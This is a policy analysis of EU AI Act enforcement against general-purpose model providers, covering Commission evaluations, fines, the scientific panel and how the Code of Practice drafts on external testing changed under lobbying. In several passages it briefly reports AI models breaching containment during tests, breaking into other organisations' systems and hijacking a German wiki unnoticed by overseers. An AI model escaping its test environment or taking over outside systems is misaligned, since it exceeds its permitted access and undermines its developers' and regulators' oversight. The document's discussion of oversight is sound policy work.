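The AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can check a provider's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground does not require the AI Office to request information first, and "in particular" means that it need not wait for an alert either.

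To check whether the signatory in the example had tested its model properly, the AI Office would have to ask the signatory for information before running its own evaluation. It could skip that step if it wanted to find out whether the model could carry out a serious cyberattack.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the enforcement powers began, sets out the detailed rules. Access can include the model's parameters, the computers that host it and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a time limit, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider could not comply with a connection too slow for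 serious testing.

| | External evaluation under the Code | Commission evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The signatory | The Commission, which can use its own staff or appoint experts |
| Ties that matter | Dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or associates | Ties to any provider, including contracts from at least the past 12 months |
| Depth of access | "Adequate", which the signatory judges first | Set by the Commission; can match or exceed employees' access |
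| Records of the tests | The signatory needs permission to store or analyse inputs and outputs | The Commission may order the provider to turn off logging |
| Providers covered | Signatories | All providers of general-purpose models |

The Commission can therefore demand the employee-level access that embedded evaluators are still negotiating for. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's request to see another model, but it risks a fine if it refuses a valid request from the Commission.

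The Commission can find outside experts through an open call, keep a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must assess their information security. A provider can object that an expert is not independent or competent. The provider cannot veto the appointment, but the Commission may end it if the provider proves the objection "manifestly and unequivocally".

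The rules on ties are stricter than the Code's definition of independence because they also cover work for a provider's competitors. They are looser on past contracts because the Commission only has to consider them, so a contract from ten months ago does not automatically exclude an expert.

### Corrective measures

Article 93 covers what the Commission can request when it finds a problem. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may ask a provider to:

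1. take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers;
2. reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
3. restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

These are requests in name only, because a provider that ignores one can be fined.

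The first item in Article 93 leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models. So if the Commission thinks a provider's testing was inadequate, it apparently cannot use Article 93 simply to request a better test. It can request safeguards, but only after an evaluation of its own. The third item, which covers taking a model off the market, has no such condition. But it would be odd if the Commission needed an evaluation to ask for a stronger filter and not to remove the model altogether, and a provider would surely argue this in court.

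The AI Office can avoid some of this by negotiating. If, during a structured dialogue, a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. For example, a signatory that gave its evaluators too little time could offer a full retest and tighter safeguards in the meantime.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. Under the implementing regulation, it can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has found what looks at first sight like an infringement.

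### Fines

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Google's parent company Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently when it:

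- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request under Article 91, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access for an evaluation under Article 92.

Lawfare gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Article 101 contains no such limit. The figures match those in Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

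Breaking the Code is not a listed ground for a fine. To fine the signatory in the example for its eight-day test, the Commission would have to show that the testing as a whole fell short of Article 55, and the signatory could point to its own six weeks of work. It would be much easier to punish the firm for a false statement about access in reply to a formal request. When setting the size of a fine, however, the Commission must take commitments under codes of practice into account. That probably favours signatories that have kept theirs, although the Act does not specify the effect.

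Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with redactions to protect confidential information. If the Commission drops a case, it can reopen it, for instance if the provider supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

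### The scientific panel

Article 68 provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel has 60 members, appointed for renewable 24-month terms. They advise on how to evaluate models and which models belong in the strictest tier.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the strictest tier. An alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact point for the provider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, it needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part. One third of the members, or 20, can authorise a request to a provider for information the panel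 needs, but the Commission decides whether to send it.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. It may decide not to, but an alert would make inaction harder to defend. An alert also gives the Office a clear ground for an evaluation that does not depend on the provider's paperwork.

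Several members have experience with external evaluation, including Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research; Miles Brundage, whose institute promotes AI auditing; and Matthias Samwald, who helped to write the Code. Their experience should help the AI Office recognise weak evaluations, but it also creates conflicts of interest. Members serve in a personal capacity, but if the Commission wanted to appoint Hobbhahn to evaluate an OpenAI model, it would have to consider Apollo's current arrangement with OpenAI.

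### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The Commission began with requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first ones to 24 August 2026. A Commission spokesman had confirmed them by 26 August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), so the 29 August date in some reports is too late for the first requests. That date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes. The Commission's statements, as Borak and AFP report them, do not give the day it sent the requests.

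More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. The Commission did not name them, and accounts differ on which questions each company had to answer. Mätzler describes additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models in the strictest tier. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on a Euractiv report, describes two separate sets of questions, one on copyright for the 30-plus companies and one on safety and security for selected developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen explained that the safety requests did not go to every such developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. On either account, most of the companies probably did not have to explain how they used outside evaluators.

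According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked the companies that received its safety questions what access they offered to external evaluators and how they followed up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. Virkkunen confirmed that external evaluation was a subject in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, listing "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The question about follow-up goes a little beyond the Model Report, which covers how evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed but not necessarily what the company did with each recommendation.

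OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, received a second round of questions, as the German news agency dpa reported on 9 October in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the two companies had to list every instance in which their models had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. The document does not mention external evaluators in this round or any qualified alert from the panel.

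The companies' replies are not public, so nobody outside can yet tell whether the AI Office found their external evaluations adequate.

### No known evaluation under Article 92

The Commission has announced no evaluation of its own. In early December 2026, it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This is fairly strong evidence that the Commission had not yet ordered access to either company's models. The evidence is weaker for other providers, and Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation.

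Before its powers took effect in August, the Commission had to rely on companies to give it access voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic was under pressure to share Claude Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised to secure access to Mythos "if needed" once the Commission had those powers.

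The Commission's caution may partly reflect doubts about how far those powers extend. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

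The official's position is easier to defend for the Hugging Face incident, which affected customers in the EU, than for an escape with no known effect there. Even if the official is right, the AI Office would not normally test a model that is still in development and has harmed nobody. External evaluators hired under the Code can test such a model, so an Article 92 evaluation cannot fully replace them.

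The AI Office also has to know where to look. In September, OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about a German wiki that its AI had hijacked. Outside researchers discovered the breakout, which OpenAI and the AI Office had both missed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Staff and outside help

The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The figures of 36 and over 40 may reflect different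 dates or ways of counting.

In a July 2025 statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter called for a much larger staff, with 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also wanted the Commission to recruit as the UK AI Security Institute does, by approaching leading researchers directly, hiring quickly and paying technical staff far more than governments usually do.

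About 40 people can probably manage to read the Model Reports, since the chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models in the strictest tier. Deep testing takes far more work. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI occupies six people for four months and covers only a narrow set of questions. Six people would be a sixth of the 36-person unit. The AI Office could probably run one or two evaluations on that scale at a time, but not one for every major release.

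Outside help can add to this capacity. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, in six lots covering the specified systemic risks and other work. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and member of the scientific panel, as lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

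However, contractors come from the same small field as the evaluators that companies hire. An organisation that tests a model for OpenAI this year will find it harder to show its independence if the Commission wants to appoint it next year, even to evaluate a different company's model. The Commission may therefore have fewer evaluators to choose from as companies engage more of them under the Code.

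## How the drafts changed and what companies asked for

Thirteen experts wrote the Code, publishing drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. Companies argued throughout that outside testing should be optional. The experts rejected that argument, but they also removed some provisions for evaluators who test a model before its release, including an explicit right to report their own results.

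### From "sufficient" testing to a default with exceptions

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) had the broadest rule. Under Sub-Measure 17.1, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The experts might also review the company's evidence, its safeguards, its Framework and its report on the model. The draft listed no exceptions, but it was mostly an outline. The drafters asked readers when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, who should count as an appropriate evaluator, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

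A month later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a signatory to use outside assessors for a systemic risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A signatory that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

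The second draft also allowed assessors who tested a model before release to report their results independently, and it barred the company from retaliating against them or keeping their experiments. For tests after release, the draft called for a "safe harbour", meaning rules that protect researchers who act in good faith from legal or financial consequences. Its proposed key performance indicators included giving assessors access within 30 days of a request and letting them publish after a 60-day notice period.

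The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reversed the earlier default by requiring outside assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" (Commitment II.11). Measure II.11.1 set out the conditions. The draft also removed all key performance indicators (KPIs). The final text kept outside testing as the default but narrowed the outside evaluators' role from assessing risk to evaluating the model.

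| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Outside assessment in either of two situations | Outside assessment by default | Outside model evaluation by default, for each systemic risk |
| What excuses a provider | No listed exceptions | No added risk and enough in-house expertise; failed search | A "sufficiently safe" model | A similarly safe or safer model; failed search |
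| Who may test | AI Office and "appropriate" third parties | The AI Office, assessors it recognises, or others who meet four criteria | Independent external assessors | Qualified evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence |
| Access before release | Left open | "Sufficient" access, including grey-box and white-box | Grey-box or white-box access, data and computing | "Adequate" access; model internals and the helpful-only version as appropriate |
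| Access after release | "Meaningful" independent testing, as appropriate | "Secure and non-restrictive" access to deployed models | Exploratory outside assessments | Free access to the marketed version and the one with the fewest safeguards |
| Protection for testers | Assurances of non-retaliation, as an example | No retaliation and independent reporting before release; safe harbour after it | No mention in Commitment II.11, which leaves the detail to Measure II.11.2 | No retaliation and a limit on publication delays, for researchers selected after release |

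The entries on grey-box and white-box access follow the companies' own descriptions of the measures they opposed.

The change from risk assessment to model evaluation narrows what an outside evaluator can judge. An outsider who assesses risk can question whether a company drew the right conclusion from its tests, or whether its safeguards match the danger. One who only evaluates the model can report that it wrote working attack code in 30 of 100 attempts (an invented figure), but the company decides whether that is acceptable.

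### How companies reached the drafters

According to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, the drafters planned to discuss the first draft with around 1,000 stakeholders in four working groups. They received 354 survey responses on that draft and 336 on the second.

Companies that develop models also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The third draft lists these separately from the survey and the working groups, and lists no equivalent workshops for researchers or civil society. The workshops made practical sense because the developers knew best which tests were feasible, but they also gave the companies that the Code would regulate an extra chance to argue their case. In Küsters's *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, warns that the influence of major US technology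 companies could result in a Code that merely legitimises what companies already do.

Companies also lobbied national governments. This mattered because the drafters met member states' representatives on the AI Board, which would later help to assess the Code. *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in Germany's public lobby register (Lobbyregister), records that Google Germany GmbH filed a joint paper by model providers, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025), which it had sent to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025. The paper is marked "confidential" and does not name the companies that endorsed it.

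Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent the economics ministry four papers on the AI Act between December 2024 and April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). They include *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), sent on 10 February, and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), sent on 8 April. The February paper and the joint paper share a passage on technical documentation almost word for word, so there was probably some coordination, but the overlap doesn't establish that Microsoft endorsed the joint paper.

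The register covers lobbying of the German government and parliament. It does not show what the ministries did with the papers or what the companies said in the drafters' workshops.

### The case against mandatory outside testing

The text of the Act gives the companies a good argument, because Article 55 and recital 114 leave open who does the testing. Microsoft concluded in its April paper that providers could choose between internal and external tests. eco is a German association with about 1,000 member companies from the internet industry. Its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds the democratic argument that lawmakers agreed the Act as a compromise between competing interests, so any additions should go through the legislature.

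Companies were free not to sign the Code, but they could not know what other proof of compliance the Commission would accept. The Commission could also have given the Code legal force across the EU at that time, and The Decoder suggested after the first draft that this might make outside testing compulsory.

However, recital 114 calls for internal or external testing "as appropriate", and someone has to decide when each is appropriate. The second draft describes its conditions for external assessment as the drafters' interpretation of the recital, which is a reasonable use of a code meant to spell out the Act's duties. The companies' reading would have left the choice entirely to each provider, with no guidance on how to make it.

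Second, they argued that there were too few good evaluators. Microsoft pointed out that few outsiders could assess systemic risks at the level of the model, that the science was young, and that nobody had well-founded criteria for judging whether an outside test was valid. A compulsory test could therefore take engineers away from more useful safety work and produce an unreliable result. A poor test that found nothing might make a dangerous model look safe. Microsoft also thought it was too early to fix evaluators' qualifications, because doing so could exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds.

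This is a strong argument for an exception when a company can't find a qualified evaluator, and for some flexibility about credentials. It is a weaker argument for making all outside testing optional, because evaluators are unlikely to hire and train more staff without steady demand. eco argued that providers had the necessary expertise themselves and an interest in minimising risk. They do, but they also have an interest in releasing models quickly, and outside testing is meant to protect against that conflict of interest.

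Providers also worried about losing control of their release dates. They told the drafters that compulsory outside assessment could become an approval system in practice, because an evaluator who needed another month might delay a launch even without the legal power to stop it. In response, the second draft stressed that companies could reject assessors' recommendations.

The strongest language was about security and trade secrets. The joint paper calls grey-box, white-box and "non-restrictive" access a "red line". It argues that such access could create serious vulnerabilities and conflict with the draft's own security rules, since a provider would have to guard its model's parameters closely while opening the model's internal workings to outsiders. The paper proposes limiting outsiders to API-based access.

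In its February paper, Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with enough time, engineering support and computing budgets. It thought this went far beyond the emerging practice of admitting selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. For tests after release, it wanted the Code to recognise alternatives such as external research, responsible disclosure (telling the company about a flaw before making it public) and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws).

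"Non-restrictive" was a poor choice of word, even though the drafters paired it with "secure" and allowed companies to set rules of engagement. But the alternatives would not reveal everything that a thorough evaluation can. A bug bounty for the public version can show that someone can get past its safeguards but may reveal little about what the model could do without them. Companies can provide a helpful-only version and even fine-tuning through an API, and if they did, evaluators limited to API access would mainly lose activations and gradients. The joint paper doesn't offer a helpful-only version or fine-tuning.

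It also opposes letting assessors publish their results, arguing that this could discourage companies from cooperating. That might be true of voluntary testing, but a company that has committed to outside tests can't simply stop cooperating. A veto over publication would let it suppress the findings the public most needs.

Some of the lobbying exaggerated what the drafts required. *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), a one-page briefing that Google sent to members of the German parliament in February, criticised compulsory third-party risk assessments at every step of development. The second draft made these assessments compulsory only before release, and only for some risks. It called for outside assessment throughout a model's life "as appropriate".

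### Which requests match the final text

| Request | Source | Match | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make outside testing optional | Joint paper, Microsoft, eco | No | It is the default, with two exceptions |
| Limit outsiders to API access | Joint paper | Partly | The list of access still includes activations and gradients, but only "as appropriate" |
| Drop "non-restrictive" access | Joint paper, Microsoft | Mostly | Companies set the criteria, researcher numbers and security measures |
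| Leave publication to the provider | Joint paper | Before release only | No clear right to publish before release; a limit on delays after it |
| Stop requiring companies to report disagreements with assessors | Joint paper | Yes | Companies explain whether and how evaluators' input informed the decision |
| Justify the choice of assessor only on request | Joint paper | No | The justification goes in the Model Report |
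| Count only "substantial" added risk | Joint paper | Mostly | Companies may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase risk |
| Replace six-monthly evaluations with ones tied to material changes | Joint paper | Partly | The six-month rule remains for the most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed |
| Take large-scale discrimination off the main list of risks | Joint paper | Yes | It is an example to consider, not a specified risk |
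| Take harmful manipulation off that list | Microsoft | No | It is a specified risk |

The two requests about the list of risks matter for outside testing because it is presumed only for the specified risks and any others the company itself identifies.

Suppose a company with an excellent security team builds a model that is clearly better at hacking than anything on the market. The second draft would have required outside assessors because of the added risk. The joint paper proposed that outside assessment only be encouraged, and only when a model added risk and its provider lacked the expertise to assess it, so this company could have tested the model alone without going against a recommendation. The final text requires an outside evaluator unless the company searches early and finds none.

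Under the second draft, a company that knew little about biology would have needed outside assessors even if its new model was no riskier than its last one. Under the final text, that company can use the similar-model exception if it meets the conditions. But the final exception mostly limits companies to comparisons with their own earlier models, while the second draft allowed comparison with any model already on the EU market.

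Evaluators who test models before release lost the most as the drafts changed. The second draft would have required companies to let them report their results independently, but the final text leaves publication largely to their contracts with the companies. Of the changes that weakened outside scrutiny, this one most closely matches a company request.

The revisions were better for researchers who test released models. The second draft included access to deployed models, and the final text adds access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The proposed 60-day wait before publication became a limit of 30 business days, with an exception. Both changes went against the requests in the joint paper.

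### How much the companies influenced

The drafters themselves linked two changes to companies' concerns. One was to the deadline for safety reports, which the first draft had signatories send to the AI Office before the decisions the reports concerned. In the second draft, the drafters explained that providers feared this would suggest they needed approval, so the report was now due at release. The final Code kept that deadline.

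The second case is the set of conditions and exceptions that first appeared in December 2024. The drafters listed the providers' objections, including the shortage of evaluators, and presented the new conditions as a response. But the revision was also meant to answer other groups, which had asked for stricter rules. The drafters had already raised the industry's immaturity in the first draft, before receiving any comments on that draft. Companies may have raised it earlier, because the first draft drew on a public consultation and a workshop with providers.

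The other matches have several possible explanations. The joint paper asked the drafters to delete a KPI under which an outside auditor would check whether a company had followed its Framework. The third draft dropped that KPI along with every other one, so a general decision to simplify the Code explains the change just as well as lobbying does. The Commission was promoting simpler regulation at the time, and its AI Office gave the drafters legal advice. The Act's definition of systemic risk could also have led the drafters to move discrimination off the main list without any lobbying, although the companies based their own argument on that definition.

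The removal of the right to report results before release is harder to explain as simplification, because keeping that right would have taken only a few words. Company pressure is a plausible cause, especially since the joint paper asked for this change directly. But the paper's date, 25 February, is only the day Google sent it to a German ministry. That date does not show when the drafters saw the request or whether it persuaded them.

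The timing also suggests that companies could not simply dictate the text. The third draft appeared on 11 March, after the joint paper and Microsoft's February paper had reached German ministries, yet it made outside assessment the default. In April, Microsoft was still objecting to the draft's emphasis on white-box or grey-box access. In an open letter reported in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve digital industry associations called the third draft encouraging but still insufficient.

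Industry was more positive about the final version. *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), from the German digital association Bitkom, describes it as simpler than the early drafts and closer to the Act, but still warns of heavy bureaucracy. BSA (2025), which represents software companies including Microsoft, welcomed the final Code's protection of trade secrets. Both groups were judging the Code as a whole, so their comments do not show that companies were satisfied with the rules on outside testing.

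Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code, but still listed the exposure of trade secrets among its concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025). Five months earlier, in a paper sent to the German government, it had called white-box access a red line. The Code still lists activations and gradients, but the words "as appropriate" let Google be the first to decide whether an evaluator needs them.

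## What rights groups and safety organisations asked for

Most of the rights groups and safety organisations that published comments on the drafts wanted outside testing to be the default, while companies wanted it to be optional. But the groups objected most strongly to the list of risks that companies had to assess. In March 2025, the third draft made it optional to assess discrimination, invasion of privacy and other risks to fundamental rights. This also affected outside testing, because external assessors were only required to examine the risks that the company had identified.

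### Arguments for outside testing by default

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), published nine days after the third draft, made the fullest case for compulsory outside testing. Lisa Soder works at interface, a think tank, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, one of the nonprofits that later complained to EU leaders about providers' self-declarations. They point to scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that profit and conflicts of interest undermine internal checks. They think the problem is worse for AI models because testers have so much freedom in choosing their methods that a company could steer the result.

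They also point out that EU law requires outside assessment of medical devices and machines, and that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, subjects the largest platforms to external scrutiny every year. They ask why AI models should be exempt when products such as syringes and boilers need an outside assessment.

Platform audits are a better comparison than boiler inspections because they began before anyone had much experience of doing them. Boiler inspectors can rely on settled technical standards, which AI evaluators mostly lack. Lawmakers wrote outside checks into the legislation for both platforms and boilers, but not for AI models. The AI Act even lets providers of most high-risk AI systems, including programs that rank job applicants, assess their own compliance. The comparison shows that compulsory outside testing would be normal in EU law, but not that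 the Act already required it.

Soder and Oueslati argue that testing would help European firms that build products on other companies' models, in answer to the objection that it stifles innovation. A start-up can't make a large AI company prove that its model is safe, as a carmaker can with its parts suppliers. An independent assessment would give every such firm credible information about the model, at little cost compared with the millions or billions spent on training. However, the firms would benefit only if they could see the results, and under the final Code the detailed results go to the AI Office.

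The two authors recommend that:

- companies be exempt only if they can't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search;
- the AI Office accredit assessors and supervise them;
- the EU and its member states support the market for assessments with grants and competitions, and explore building up government testing bodies.

On 28 March 2025, the human rights organisation WITNESS called for robust third-party assessments by default for "all" general-purpose models. Taken literally, this would include models below the strictest tier, which the draft's rules on outside assessment did not cover. WITNESS also objected to exempting a model because it resembled a "similarly safe" one, and said such concessions were unprecedented in the regulation of other technologies.

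The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) commented on the first draft, asking for periodic independent assessments throughout a model's life and for accredited evaluators with no conflicts of interest.

These groups disagreed about whether the third draft was an improvement. WITNESS thought it had weakened the requirements for outside evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exclude themselves. The institute is right about the change from the second draft, but WITNESS may have been comparing the third with the first, which listed no exceptions. The wording was evidently ambiguous, since Küsters also considered the role of external evaluations unclear.

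Organisations that specialise in testing models left fewer public records of what they asked for. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risks, writes in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that METR and the research organisation RAND took part in the drafting. Neither METR nor Apollo Research appears to have published comments on the drafts, so it is hard to judge how much of what they wanted reached the final text.

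### When rights risks became optional

The third draft had one list of risks that every signatory had to assess and another for "potential consideration". The optional list included risks to privacy, free expression and non-discrimination. It also covered risks outside rights, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes its entries on major accidents and critical infrastructure.

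CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains how this limited outside assessors. CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, welcomed the draft's commitment on external assessment and wanted it kept. But the draft did not require assessors to consider whether a company had left out a risk or chosen the wrong ones. If a company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, assessors could spend weeks on cyberattacks without being asked about discrimination. The draft also required companies to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the risks on the compulsory list.

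*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, also objects to the same limit on outside assessment. Its 16 signatories include the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe. They wanted the compulsory list to cover fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. They also rejected the argument that the Code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks, because only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse material.

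The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected too. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and seven others signed a letter to Virkkunen, which Eunews dates to 25 March 2025. They insisted that they had never meant the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary, and urged her to reject the Code if necessary. They did not discuss who should do the testing.

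The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the draft contained no concrete measures to protect access to reliable information.

The drafters had based the change on the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators replied that once a model is in the strictest tier, its provider must assess all its systemic risks, not only those specific to such capabilities. This reading is hard to reconcile with the definition's wording, which lawmakers can't change by explaining later what they intended. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, so treating them as secondary is equally hard to defend.

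CDT argues more convincingly that some risks to rights meet even the narrow definition. It cites research in which larger language models were better than smaller ones at interpreting African American English, but were also more prejudiced against it. If prejudice grows with a model's size and skill, it is arguably specific to the most capable models. However, the research covers only one kind of bias, and the argument would not cover harms that older and weaker models can already cause, such as by generating abusive images.

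The drafters also thought other laws would deal with these risks better. CDT points out that the DSA's duty to assess risks to rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT adds that the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems mostly bind the company that builds the finished product, and a small firm selling a recruitment tool can do little about bias in a model somebody else trained.

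### Where the two camps differed

The clearest disagreement was over which risks should come first. Commenting on the first draft, CDT Europe (2024) objected that it listed cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks first and discrimination, which researchers had documented, last. CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the cyber and CBRN risks from existing technology, and it thought loss of control was a vague idea with little evidence of severe risk. It wanted the drafters to rank the risks from least to most speculative, or to state that the order meant nothing, so that small companies would not spend their limited resources on remote dangers. It also worried that companies trying to prevent broadly defined risks would block legitimate speech and scientific research.

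Campos, by contrast, welcomed a compulsory list of risks with these dangers at the top. Companies had been choosing which risks to test for, so one might cover persuasion and another cyberattacks. A common minimum would make them all test for the same basic set.

Events have weakened CDT Europe's argument about cyber offence, most obviously when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But its case for discrimination testing doesn't depend on that argument. In 2025 it asked for rights risks to be added to the compulsory list, without asking for the other risks to be removed.

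The two sides overlapped. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the safety of advanced AI, signed the joint letter on fundamental rights and child protection. So did the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had praised the rules on external assessment.

In these documents, the organisations differed at most in emphasis over how many outsiders should get access, and none argued for admitting only a vetted few. Soder and Oueslati focused on formal assessments before release and wanted a network of accredited organisations that companies would trust with commercially sensitive details, which implies a fairly small group. CAIDP also asked for accredited evaluators, but wanted safe harbours for research as well. These proposals are compatible because accreditation determines who can carry out an official assessment, while a safe harbour protects people who look for problems on their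 own initiative.

Rights groups and safety organisations also both wanted more openness, though rights groups campaigned harder for it. CDT complained that the third draft of the Code had reversed the approach to publication. The second draft had encouraged companies to publish their Frameworks and reports, with redactions where needed, while the third required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Campos also lists public transparency among the Code's shortcomings, but he cares more about what governments will learn. He especially values their chance to read external evaluators' "unfiltered opinions", whether or not the public sees them.

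### The last weeks before publication

Civil society groups had less contact with the drafters than companies did. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC, which represents consumer groups, was grateful for a workshop the drafters held with civil society organisations on 24 March 2025. Campos counts more than ten workshops with model providers. Civil society groups could also join the general working groups, and CAIDP belonged to three of the four, but the imbalance became more contentious as the drafters neared a final text.

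On 25 June, Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They warned that the main providers had sharply reduced their transparency and the rigour of their safety testing, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. The Commission was preparing workshops for 2 and 3 July, which CAIDP describes as a last attempt to persuade companies to sign the code. Hinton and Russell also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators in 2026.

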